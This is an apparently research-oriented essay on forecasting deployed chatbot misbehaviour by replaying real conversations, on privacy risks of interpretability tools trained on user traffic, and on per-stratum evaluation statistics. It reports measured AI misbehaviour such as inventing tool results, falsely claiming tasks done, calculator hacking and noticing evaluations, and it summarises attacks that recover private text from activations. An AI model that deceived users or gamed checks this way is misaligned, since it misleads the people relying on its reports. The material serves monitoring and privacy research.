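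Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or extremism, and the others were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result. GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them with forecasts from an improved pipeline after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. The final GPT-5.4 results are therefore a little weaker as evidence than a true advance prediction.

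### How good the forecasts were

The main comparison is with "challenging prompts", real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI cautions in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

For content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were about extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so there was no difference from which to predict a direction. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16. Replay looks better, but 13 cases is a small sample.

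According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors, including the one for calculator hacking, were roughly ten times larger.

For GPT-5.4, replay predicted misbehaviour rates no better on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. So replay is mainly useful for catching changes, and a team that expects little change may not need it.

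OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a behaviour that rare. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for has to be more common to be found. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. For them to be confident of seeing it ten times, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

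### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise a replay by giving GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

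They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want. These occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays, and 0.84% to 76% of evaluation transcripts, depending on the evaluation.

This is a much better result than the synthetic audits produced, but in the replays GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so every earlier reply was in its own style. The test doesn't show whether a model would detect something odd in a prefix full of another model's replies. Real conversations also contain some test-like content. The ones GPT-5.2 mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has more of these because many of its users were hobbyists.

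### Agent runs need simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on files, servers and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools while GPT-5.5 continued about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent.

The simulator could consult the original run, so the same command could get the same result, including a temporary network failure. It could execute commands in a copy of the codebase from the date of that run. It could look up past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to some network services. With all four aids, a judge model could barely tell simulated continuations from real ones, as described earlier. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates of misbehaviour were also close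 to those in real use.

The runs were a uniform sample of only those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Runs that depend heavily on outside services may be harder to reconstruct. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different approach, and a forecast would be most interesting in those cases.

### Can WildChat replace private traffic?

Few outsiders can access OpenAI's logs, so the team tested whether WildChat prefixes could be used instead. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. These are averages, whereas the 1.5 above is a median. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

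*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a fuller account that adds the models o3 and GPT-5. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of the five models and graded the new replies in 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so WildChat could still be used to tell common failures from rare ones.

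The prefixes elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in deployment, even though about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The people who wrote the prompts had never used a model that did this, so old prompts can evidently reveal new behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, though the two figures may average the errors differently. By either figure, WildChat is a poor guide to agents. Even the production data in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent runs than Codex.

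Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0, and the effect was largest for concealed uncertainty.

### From behaviour to activations

These experiments measured what models wrote. The same prefixes could also supply activations for interpretability tools, though none of the experiments tested this. A team would put each prefix into the production chat template, let the model under study reply, and record its activations. It could then fit an SAE to the activations, or use the graders' verdicts as labels for testing a probe.

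The labels would be very uneven. GPT-5.4 reached 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, and at that rate 100,000 replays would yield about 35 positive examples and nearly 100,000 negative ones. That is plenty of negatives for estimating a probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, but too few positives for estimating its miss rate with any precision.

It is tempting to go further and argue that if WildChat predicts misbehaviour within a factor of 2.44, a tool that works on WildChat should work in deployment. This doesn't follow. Let $D(h)$ be the share of prefix $h$ in a dataset, $b(h)$ the chance that the model misbehaves after it, and $\ell(h)$ the tool's error on the resulting activations. The two averages are

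$$r = \sum_h D(h)\,b(h), \qquad E = \sum_h D(h)\,\ell(h)$$

Two datasets can have the same $r$ and very different $E$. Suppose a model lies about a tool's result in 20 of every 100,000 replies, in both short and long conversations. Any mix of short and long conversations then predicts the rate perfectly. But if a probe misses 5% of the lies in short conversations and 60% in long ones, its miss rate depends on the mix. If 90% of the conversations in a public log are short, the probe's miss rate there is 10.5%. In a deployment where only 30% are short, the miss rate is 43.5%.

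Rates can also agree by chance. Williams and colleagues note that errors from the simulated environment sometimes partly offset errors from the prefixes.

Sheahan and Carroll's post also shows that two evaluations can rank models almost identically while using very different inputs. They had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic audits of serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although ordinary chats and elaborate invented scenarios have little text in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality. An SAE's reconstruction error could still differ a lot between the two kinds of text.

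A company could test the inference directly by copying the fifth step of Deployment Simulation. It would score a tool on WildChat replays, on replays of its own recent traffic, and on real traffic after release, then publish the differences so that outsiders know roughly how far to trust a WildChat score. If the company replays a model's own traffic through that model with exactly the same tokens, the activations on the prefix should match those from deployment apart from small numerical differences, so the company can focus on comparing the replies.

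### Another model's words in the prefix

Replay makes only the last reply on-policy, because the earlier replies come from the original model. A WildChat conversation with three exchanges of average length has roughly 2,200 tokens. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the first two replies, which total about 880 tokens. If the new last reply is as long as the one it replaces, the studied model writes only about 440 tokens, a fifth of the total. A team that wants activations from text the studied model wrote should take them from that reply, though they still depend on the older model's earlier text.

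Users' follow-up messages also respond to the old model's answers. If GPT-3.5 invented a programming function and the user replied, "That function doesn't exist," a current model has to respond in the replay as if it had made the mistake, even though it might not have. A corpus of such prefixes will contain too many corrections of the old model's errors and too few reactions to the new model's.

This seems to have mattered little for OpenAI's forecasts, since the largest errors came from the test environment, not the prefixes. Early experiments with several simulated turns also didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive models from one company, and Vicuna-13B surely differs more from a current model than they do from each other. Nobody has shown that this affects activations as little as it affects rates.

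Using only opening messages would remove the problem, since no model has replied yet, and about 59% of WildChat conversations have only one exchange. But the corpus would then have no long conversations. A team could instead have a simulated user respond to the new replies, but this would bring back the excess politeness. The best choice probably depends on the tool. A probe for injected instructions in tool results can work with another model's replies, as the earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests, but a probe for an agent's own plans may not.

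### Who is missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues excluded business traffic and used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. WildChat's users went further and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had expected volunteers' chats to under-represent sensitive uses. That seems likely, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

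Let $q(x)$ be the share of conversation $x$ in all traffic and $s(x)$ the chance that its user allows its use. The distribution the team sees is

$$q_{\text{seen}}(x) = \frac{q(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,s(x')}$$

Suppose 10% of conversations are about health, and users share 30% of those and 60% of the rest. Health then makes up 0.03/(0.03 + 0.54) = 5.3% of the sample. Giving each health conversation about twice the weight of the others would restore the topic's share, but to work out that weight, the team needs at least a count of topics in the conversations users didn't share. Even then, people who share their health conversations may ask different questions from people who don't.

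For excluded business traffic, $s(x)$ is zero, and no weight can fix the resulting support gap. Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal the problem, because the production rates come from traffic that passed the same filters. The median error of 1.5 therefore applies to consumers who share their data. A bank that deploys the same model for its staff would learn little from that figure about the forecast error on its own traffic, and may be the only party with the logs needed to measure it.

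## Protecting users when tools are trained on their traffic

If a bank trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its own chat logs, the tool learns from the traffic it will later monitor, but that traffic includes customers' private messages. Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that she has lost her job, has depression and can't pay her mortgage. Restricting access to the logs doesn't protect her if someone can infer those facts from other files the interpretability project creates.

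### Where private text can leak

A project usually starts by copying conversations out of the production system. The copies need their own access controls and may remain after a user deletes the original chat. Stored activations are another copy, in a less readable form.

The tool's weights can also preserve private text. An SAE with a million alive latents has about an even chance of learning a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens, according to a rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues. One coding run that repeats the name of an unreleased product 100 times reaches that frequency in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The latent doesn't spell out the name, but anyone with the model can test which words activate it. Keeping only 2,000 random activations from a 180,000-token run would leave about one mention, so capping activations per run helps privacy as well as variety.

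Researchers label a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This selects for outliers, and for a rare latent the passages may all come from one user. A team can search public text for examples instead, but it will find none for latents that fire only on private traffic, and those latents are a main reason for using private traffic.

An activation verbalizer can expose user information more directly, because its output is text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from context. Some descriptions nearly quote the input, such as one for the couplet about a man and a carrot that included the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it". A description of the bank customer's chat might disclose her depression or, because verbalizers also invent details, say she has an illness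 she doesn't have.

### Recovering text from activations

Much of the evidence that vectors reveal text comes from embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector so that software can search for similar passages. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a passage from its embedding by repeatedly embedding a guess, comparing the result with the target and correcting the guess. The model recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes. A company that keeps only embeddings to hold less personal data may therefore still hold recoverable text, as *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal* (2026) points out.

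A language model's activations can be even easier to reverse. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and uses this to recover exact prompts. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so an attacker can identify that token by trying every one in the vocabulary. With that token fixed, the same search finds the second, and so on. For a 1,000-token chat and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 100 million checks.

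The method needs the model and an unbroken sequence of activations from one layer. Other attacks have looser requirements or work less perfectly:

- Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. Considering more candidate tokens raised the share of exact matches from 66.9% to 97.5%.
- *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, and its tests included medical dialogues. Adding noise to the activations did not prevent the recovery of text with a similar meaning, even when the noise badly damaged the model's answers.
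- *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered the meaning of a prompt from a single activation, which had gathered information from all the earlier tokens.

Shuffling activations and deleting their positions would block the token-by-token search, but single activations would still reveal something about the conversation.

Storing SAE latents instead of activations may not protect users much either. No published study seems to have measured how much text they reveal, but *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested a similar kind of data in image models. It tried to reconstruct images from the full activations, from only the strongest 5% of units, and from a bare list of which units were active. The reconstructions scored 0.559, 0.435 and 0.428 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. In the refusal experiment, the chat SAE had about 57 active latents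 per token out of 32,768. A list of 57 latents can hold about 600 bits, which is enough in principle to specify 36 tokens of text, though nobody has shown that real lists carry that much.

### What European data-protection rules imply

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying anyone from it, by means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, explained how this affects AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even when only machines can read it. The EDPB therefore concluded that regulators should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal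 data is anonymous.

Stored activations seem to fit this description of encoded information, and an SAE fitted to them is a model trained on personal data. A company that calls its SAE anonymous would need evidence that nobody can realistically extract a user's data from the weights or obtain it by querying the tool. The opinion also covers inaccurate personal data that someone infers from a model, which is relevant to false details that a verbalizer generates.

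The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) give three criteria for anonymous data. The data should contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, and nobody should be able to match it with other information about a person or draw a specific conclusion about an individual from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis before anyone can call it anonymous.

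Whether activations count as personal data can depend on who holds them. If a bank hires a contractor to analyse activations on its instructions, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would judge them from the bank's position, and the bank has the original chats. The EDPB would judge activations held by an independent laboratory from the laboratory's position, but a laboratory that can run the model can probably recover some of the text. A contract forbidding this doesn't count as a legal prohibition. If even a few people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder treats the parts separately.

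These rules may still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that parallel EU negotiations have also covered the definition of personal data.

### Removing, deleting and locking away

The simplest protection is to remove identifiers before anyone uses the conversations, as OpenAI did automatically in its Deployment Simulation study. Removing them takes little compute and prevents much casual exposure, but it can miss facts that identify someone only in combination. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

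Language models also leave in personal details when they rewrite conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had Claude Haiku 3 summarise 100 synthetic medical chats with an instruction to leave out personally identifiable information. Even so, 53% of the summaries gave the patient's gender, 49% the disease and 22% the age. The instruction listed details such as names and phone numbers, so these summaries didn't always violate it, but such an instruction is a weak defence against someone who already knows a little about the patient.

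Removing personal data also distorts the activations. Replacing the bank customer's name with a placeholder changes the activation at that token and every later one, and an SAE may learn latents for placeholders that never appear in the deployed model's inputs. Invented names look more natural. Developers who can't train a probe for personal data on real examples, as at Rakuten, need some kind of substitute anyway.

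Another option is to process activations in a stream, where the team runs a batch of conversations through the model, updates the SAE and deletes the activations. This leaves no large store to steal, and the training data can be exactly what the model processed in deployment. However, it doesn't remove anything the weights have learned, and the team has to run the model again for every new probe design, which Kramár and colleagues avoided by saving activations to disk. If a strange latent turns up later, the team also can't check which activations produced it. A small shuffled buffer is a reasonable compromise, since Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE can be trained on the same activations many times.

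A company can also keep everything in a secure environment, where researchers submit an analysis and receive only reviewed results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. The raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers. Staff reviewed every group of conversations before release and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study.

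The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Mistakes were also hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the conversations behind a strange result. They had tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

The safest interpretability result to export from such an environment is probably a score, such as the fraction of variance an SAE explains on private chats, because a reviewer can read a table of scores in a minute, while nobody can inspect 100 million weights for one customer's private information.

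### Clio and minimum group sizes

The tool behind Anthropic's pilot was first called Clio and is now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into summaries:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software embeds the answers and groups similar ones.
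3. Groups with too few accounts or conversations are dropped.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At the same 2024 prices, the first step's input alone would cost about $4,500 for 100,000 coding runs of 180,000 tokens each.

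Clio doesn't produce activations, so it can't supply an SAE's training data. It can help a team choose that data by supplying either the topic shares needed to reweight a public log or a list of situations for a simulated user to act out. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude must name a problem when labelling each conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Using those labels to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs would give a rate that is far too high.

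Minimum group sizes also remove rare behaviour. If a kind of misuse occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about ten cases. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would drop those cases or merge them into a broader group. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it therefore turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. Users' privacy then depends on access control instead of anonymity.

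Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio without its privacy check, which they tested separately. They assumed the attacker was an outsider who could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In a sample of 1,000 chats, the attack extracted the disease of 65% of targets when Clio ran on Qwen models and 17% when it ran on Claude models. Its answers were correct at least 98% of the time. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it still worked on 2% of targets when Clio ran on Claude models.

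Anthropic considers an attack that plants conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates or the research question in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. Anthropic also gave the published summaries to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who could not identify anyone in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test an attacker who plants conversations, and that sharing data with more researchers gives more people a motive to attack.

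The drop from 17% to 2% supports Anthropic's view that the attack gets harder at scale, especially since the attacker knew more symptoms in the larger test. But the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible rating. This result is harder to dismiss because the check is also supposed to catch accidental leaks, which don't require an attacker.

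### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result, whatever an attacker already knows. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training an SAE, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one user. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

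The inequality must hold in both directions. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probabilities may exceed the multiplicative limit. With $\delta = 0$, each additional user multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ users can change a probability by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Take $\varepsilon = 1$ per user. Three users can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Suppose a latent for an unusual kind of test-tampering would appear in 0.1% of training runs without their data:

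| Users whose traffic contains the behaviour | Highest possible chance that the latent appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | Over 99% |

The guarantee protects these users by limiting how much the SAE can depend on them, whether they share a rare disease or a rare way of misusing an agent. With seven users, the guarantee no longer prevents the latent from appearing, though the SAE may still fail to learn it.

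The unit of protection matters as much as $\varepsilon$. If the guarantee covers single conversations at $\varepsilon = 1$, a customer's 100 conversations can together change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, which is no protection. A guarantee for single activations would be weaker still, since one conversation produces thousands of them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private counterpart to Clio, built at Google. The system groups conversations with a private clustering method, then summarises each group from noisy keyword counts. Google researchers have since used it to study image requests without being able to look at individual images or chats (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026).

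Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania, whose guarantee covers single conversations. With $\varepsilon = 25$, the attack's precision fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. With $\varepsilon = 50$, it was 58% to 100%. Even the lower setting allows one conversation to change a probability by a factor of 72 billion, so the noise evidently protected against this attack more than the formal guarantee ensures. Urania also covers fewer topics than a pipeline without the guarantee, and it presumably loses rare topics first.

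### Training a tool under differential privacy

DP-SGD applies the guarantee to ordinary gradient-based training. To protect users, each step computes a separate gradient $g_i$ from each sampled user's data, shrinks it if it is longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the total:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right), \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

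Here $B$ is the number of users in a batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If $C = 1$ and an unusual conversation produces a gradient of length 20, the first operation, called clipping, cuts its influence to a twentieth. The noise then hides much of what remains. The total $\varepsilon$ rises with the number of steps and falls with more noise.

The noise is a bigger problem for an SAE than for a probe. An SAE with 32,768 latents on activations of 4,096 numbers has about 268 million weights. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 users per batch, the noise vector's typical length is $\sqrt{268{,}000{,}000}/1{,}000 \approx 16$ times $C$, while the average clipped gradient can't be longer than $C$. For a linear probe on the same activations, the noise is only about 0.06 times $C$. The noise doesn't rule out private SAE training, because it partly cancels over many steps and shrinks with larger batches.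 But the team would need many users and would have to track which user each activation came from, which an ordinary shuffled buffer doesn't record.

Language models can sometimes be trained with privacy guarantees and still perform well. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) trained a small model on data from 763,430 users with a privacy guarantee for each user and no significant loss of accuracy. According to *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022), early work on text classification needed an $\varepsilon$ of 100 or more for good performance, but later methods did well with a smaller $\varepsilon$ by choosing better settings and keeping the fine-tuning task close to the original training task.

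Another approach is to protect only the sensitive parts of the text. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) argue that most words in an email reveal nothing private, and their selective method produced better models than protecting every word. The method requires identifying the sensitive words first, so it has some of the same weaknesses as removing identifiers.

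Nobody appears to have published an SAE or other dictionary trained under differential privacy. The closest work may be *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses private examples to compute directions for steering a model, with a differential privacy guarantee and little loss in performance. The paper also introduces an attack that tests whether a particular example was in the private data.

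A single direction is much easier to make private than a dictionary. If the direction is an average over $n$ people and each person's activation has length at most $C$, replacing one person moves it by at most $2C/n$, so when $n$ is large, a little noise hides any one person's contribution. It therefore seems sensible to fit the SAE on public text and train only a probe on its latents with differential privacy. The probe could adapt to real traffic, but the SAE would still lack any concept that occurs only there.

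### Private synthetic text

A team can also apply differential privacy before the interpretability work begins. It trains a text generator on real conversations with DP-SGD, samples new conversations from it and deletes or locks away the originals. Anything the team later computes from the samples alone, including activations, SAE weights and top-activating examples, keeps the samples' privacy guarantee, so researchers can read and share it. The guarantee no longer holds if someone searches the original logs for better examples.

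The studied model can write the replies, as with other synthetic text, but here clipping and noise also distort the user messages. The bank's generator would probably learn how customers ask about late mortgage payments, because thousands of them do, but would be less likely to learn how three fraudsters talk an agent into changing an account number.

Long agent runs are likely to be difficult too. One employee's 180,000-token run may be the only one from a particular codebase, and a privacy guarantee for that employee prevents the generator from depending much on that run. A company that needs to study such runs will probably have to keep the real ones in a secure environment and accept that outsiders can't check them.

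## Reporting faithfulness separately for each kind of traffic

A company that has to keep its users' conversations in a secure environment can still publish a tool's scores on them. But a single overall score depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the tool. Suppose an SAE has an FVE of 0.80 in chats, 0.60 in agent runs and 0.30 in contexts over 100,000 tokens, and that activations vary equally in all three. If chats make up 70% of the tokens, agent runs 25% and long contexts 5%, the average FVE is 0.725. If the mix shifts to 30%, 60% and 10%, the same SAE's average falls to 0.63.

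Reporting the three scores separately avoids this confusion. Each slice is a stratum, a defined part of the traffic that a team scores by itself.

### Choosing the strata

A useful split separates traffic on which the tool probably performs differently, and software should be able to make it without a person reading every conversation. Seven properties are good candidates:

| Property | Example strata | Why scores may differ |
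|---|---|---|
| Format | Plain text, chat | Template markers change the activations |
| Length | Under 8,000 tokens, over 100,000 tokens | A short harmful request can get lost in a long prompt |
| Language | English, Japanese | Most fitting text is in English |
| Tool use | No tools, a few calls, hundreds of calls | Logs and error traces are rare in web text |
| Token position | First 100 tokens, later tokens | Later activations can draw on more context |
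| Author | User, model, tool | A model's plans appear in text it writes itself |
| Risk category | Cyberattacks, self-harm, neither | A missed case does more harm |

Published scores support some of these splits. *Gemma Scope* measures how much its SAEs raise a model's prediction loss on different parts of the Pile. The SAEs did best on mathematics problems, possibly because those are formulaic, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The researchers suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. A company with many Japanese users should therefore score Japanese separately.

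An activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the first 1,000 tokens of a 180,000-token run are no harder to reconstruct than the same tokens in a short run. It therefore makes sense to group activations by position when evaluating an SAE. For a probe that classifies a whole prompt, the prompts need to be grouped by total length.

The team should define the strata before looking at any scores and sample enough conversations from each. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 50 from a stratum that makes up 5% of conversations. Sampling the strata equally gives each a usable score, and the team can then weight those scores by each stratum's share of deployment conversations to get the overall score.

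### The cost of too many strata

Combining properties multiplies the number of strata. For example, 3 formats, 4 length bands, 5 languages and 4 risk categories make 240 strata. A test set of 12,000 conversations would average 50 per stratum, and many strata would have almost none. If a probe catches 90% of 50 bad conversations, the 95% interval is roughly 82% to 98%, which is too wide to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one.

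Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size needed to compare two systems on the same items:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on an item. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If $\omega^2$ is 1/9, detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 independent items, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 88. A team testing a new SAE for a 0.03 improvement over the old one in each of 20 strata would need over 19,000 conversations.

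More strata also produce more chance findings. Suppose the tool works equally well in 20 strata, and the team flags any stratum whose 95% interval excludes the true common score. The chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With 240 strata, the team should expect 12 false flags. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%. With 20 strata, it makes each interval about 1.54 times as wide, so keeping the original width would take about 2.4 times as much data.

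A reasonable compromise is to report each property separately. The example then needs 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 16 rows instead of 240. Separate reporting can hide a problem that occurs only in a combination of properties, such as Japanese agent runs, so the team can add a few combinations it has a specific reason to worry about. If it finds another suspicious combination while exploring the results, it should test that combination on new conversations before reporting a weakness.

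### Intervals from whole conversations

A tool's errors within one conversation tend to be high or low together, and Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the difference between the score on item $i$ in cluster $c$ and the overall mean. With $n$ items in total,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i d_{i,c}\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the differences within each cluster before squaring them. Differences in the same direction raise the standard error, while unrelated ones mostly cancel, which gives roughly the ordinary standard error for independent items. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44.

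The difference can be much larger for activations. In the earlier example of 100 agent runs with 2,000 activations each, treating the activations as independent would make the interval about 14 times too narrow.

Because FVE is a ratio of two averages, it's easier to get its interval by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. From a stratum with $K$ conversations, draw $K$ conversations at random, allowing repeats.
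2. Add up the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean over all the selected tokens in those conversations.
3. Compute FVE from the two totals.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used a similar method to compare the most important latents in different SAEs. It resampled its 75 test articles 1,000 times and reranked the latents each time. If a few users contribute many conversations, or many coding runs use the same codebase, the team should resample whole users or codebases instead.

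Resampling can't give a reliable interval for a tiny stratum. If a probe misses none of 20 bad conversations, every resample also has no misses, so the interval has zero width. The usual formula based on the normal distribution also gives zero width, while an exact binomial interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to about 17%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include many strata of agent runs. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that can do much of the routine work of comparing evaluations statistically, and observes that researchers mostly publish scores without error bars.

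Some scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of conversations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six of them five times each on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two scores from single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable, where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds. For one test, which checks whether removing a concept's latents hurts only the probe for that concept, this threshold was 0.083 in a setting where the average score was only 0.094. For the most reliable probing test, it was 0.008. A team should repeat a noisy test with several seeds before attributing a difference to the traffic.

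### Combining the strata

A post-stratified average weights each stratum's score $F_g$ by its share of deployment, $w_g$. If the strata come from separate samples, the standard error follows from theirs:

$$\bar F = \sum_g w_g F_g, \qquad \text{SE}(\bar F) = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\text{SE}_g^2}$$

Suppose the standard errors in the opening example are 0.005 for chats, 0.02 for agent runs and 0.06 for long contexts. With the 70/25/5 mix, the average is 0.725 with an interval of about ±0.013. The long-context score has an interval of ±0.12 but adds little to the average's interval because its weight is only 5%. If the strata split tokens from the same conversations, their errors are correlated, and the team should resample conversations once for all strata together.

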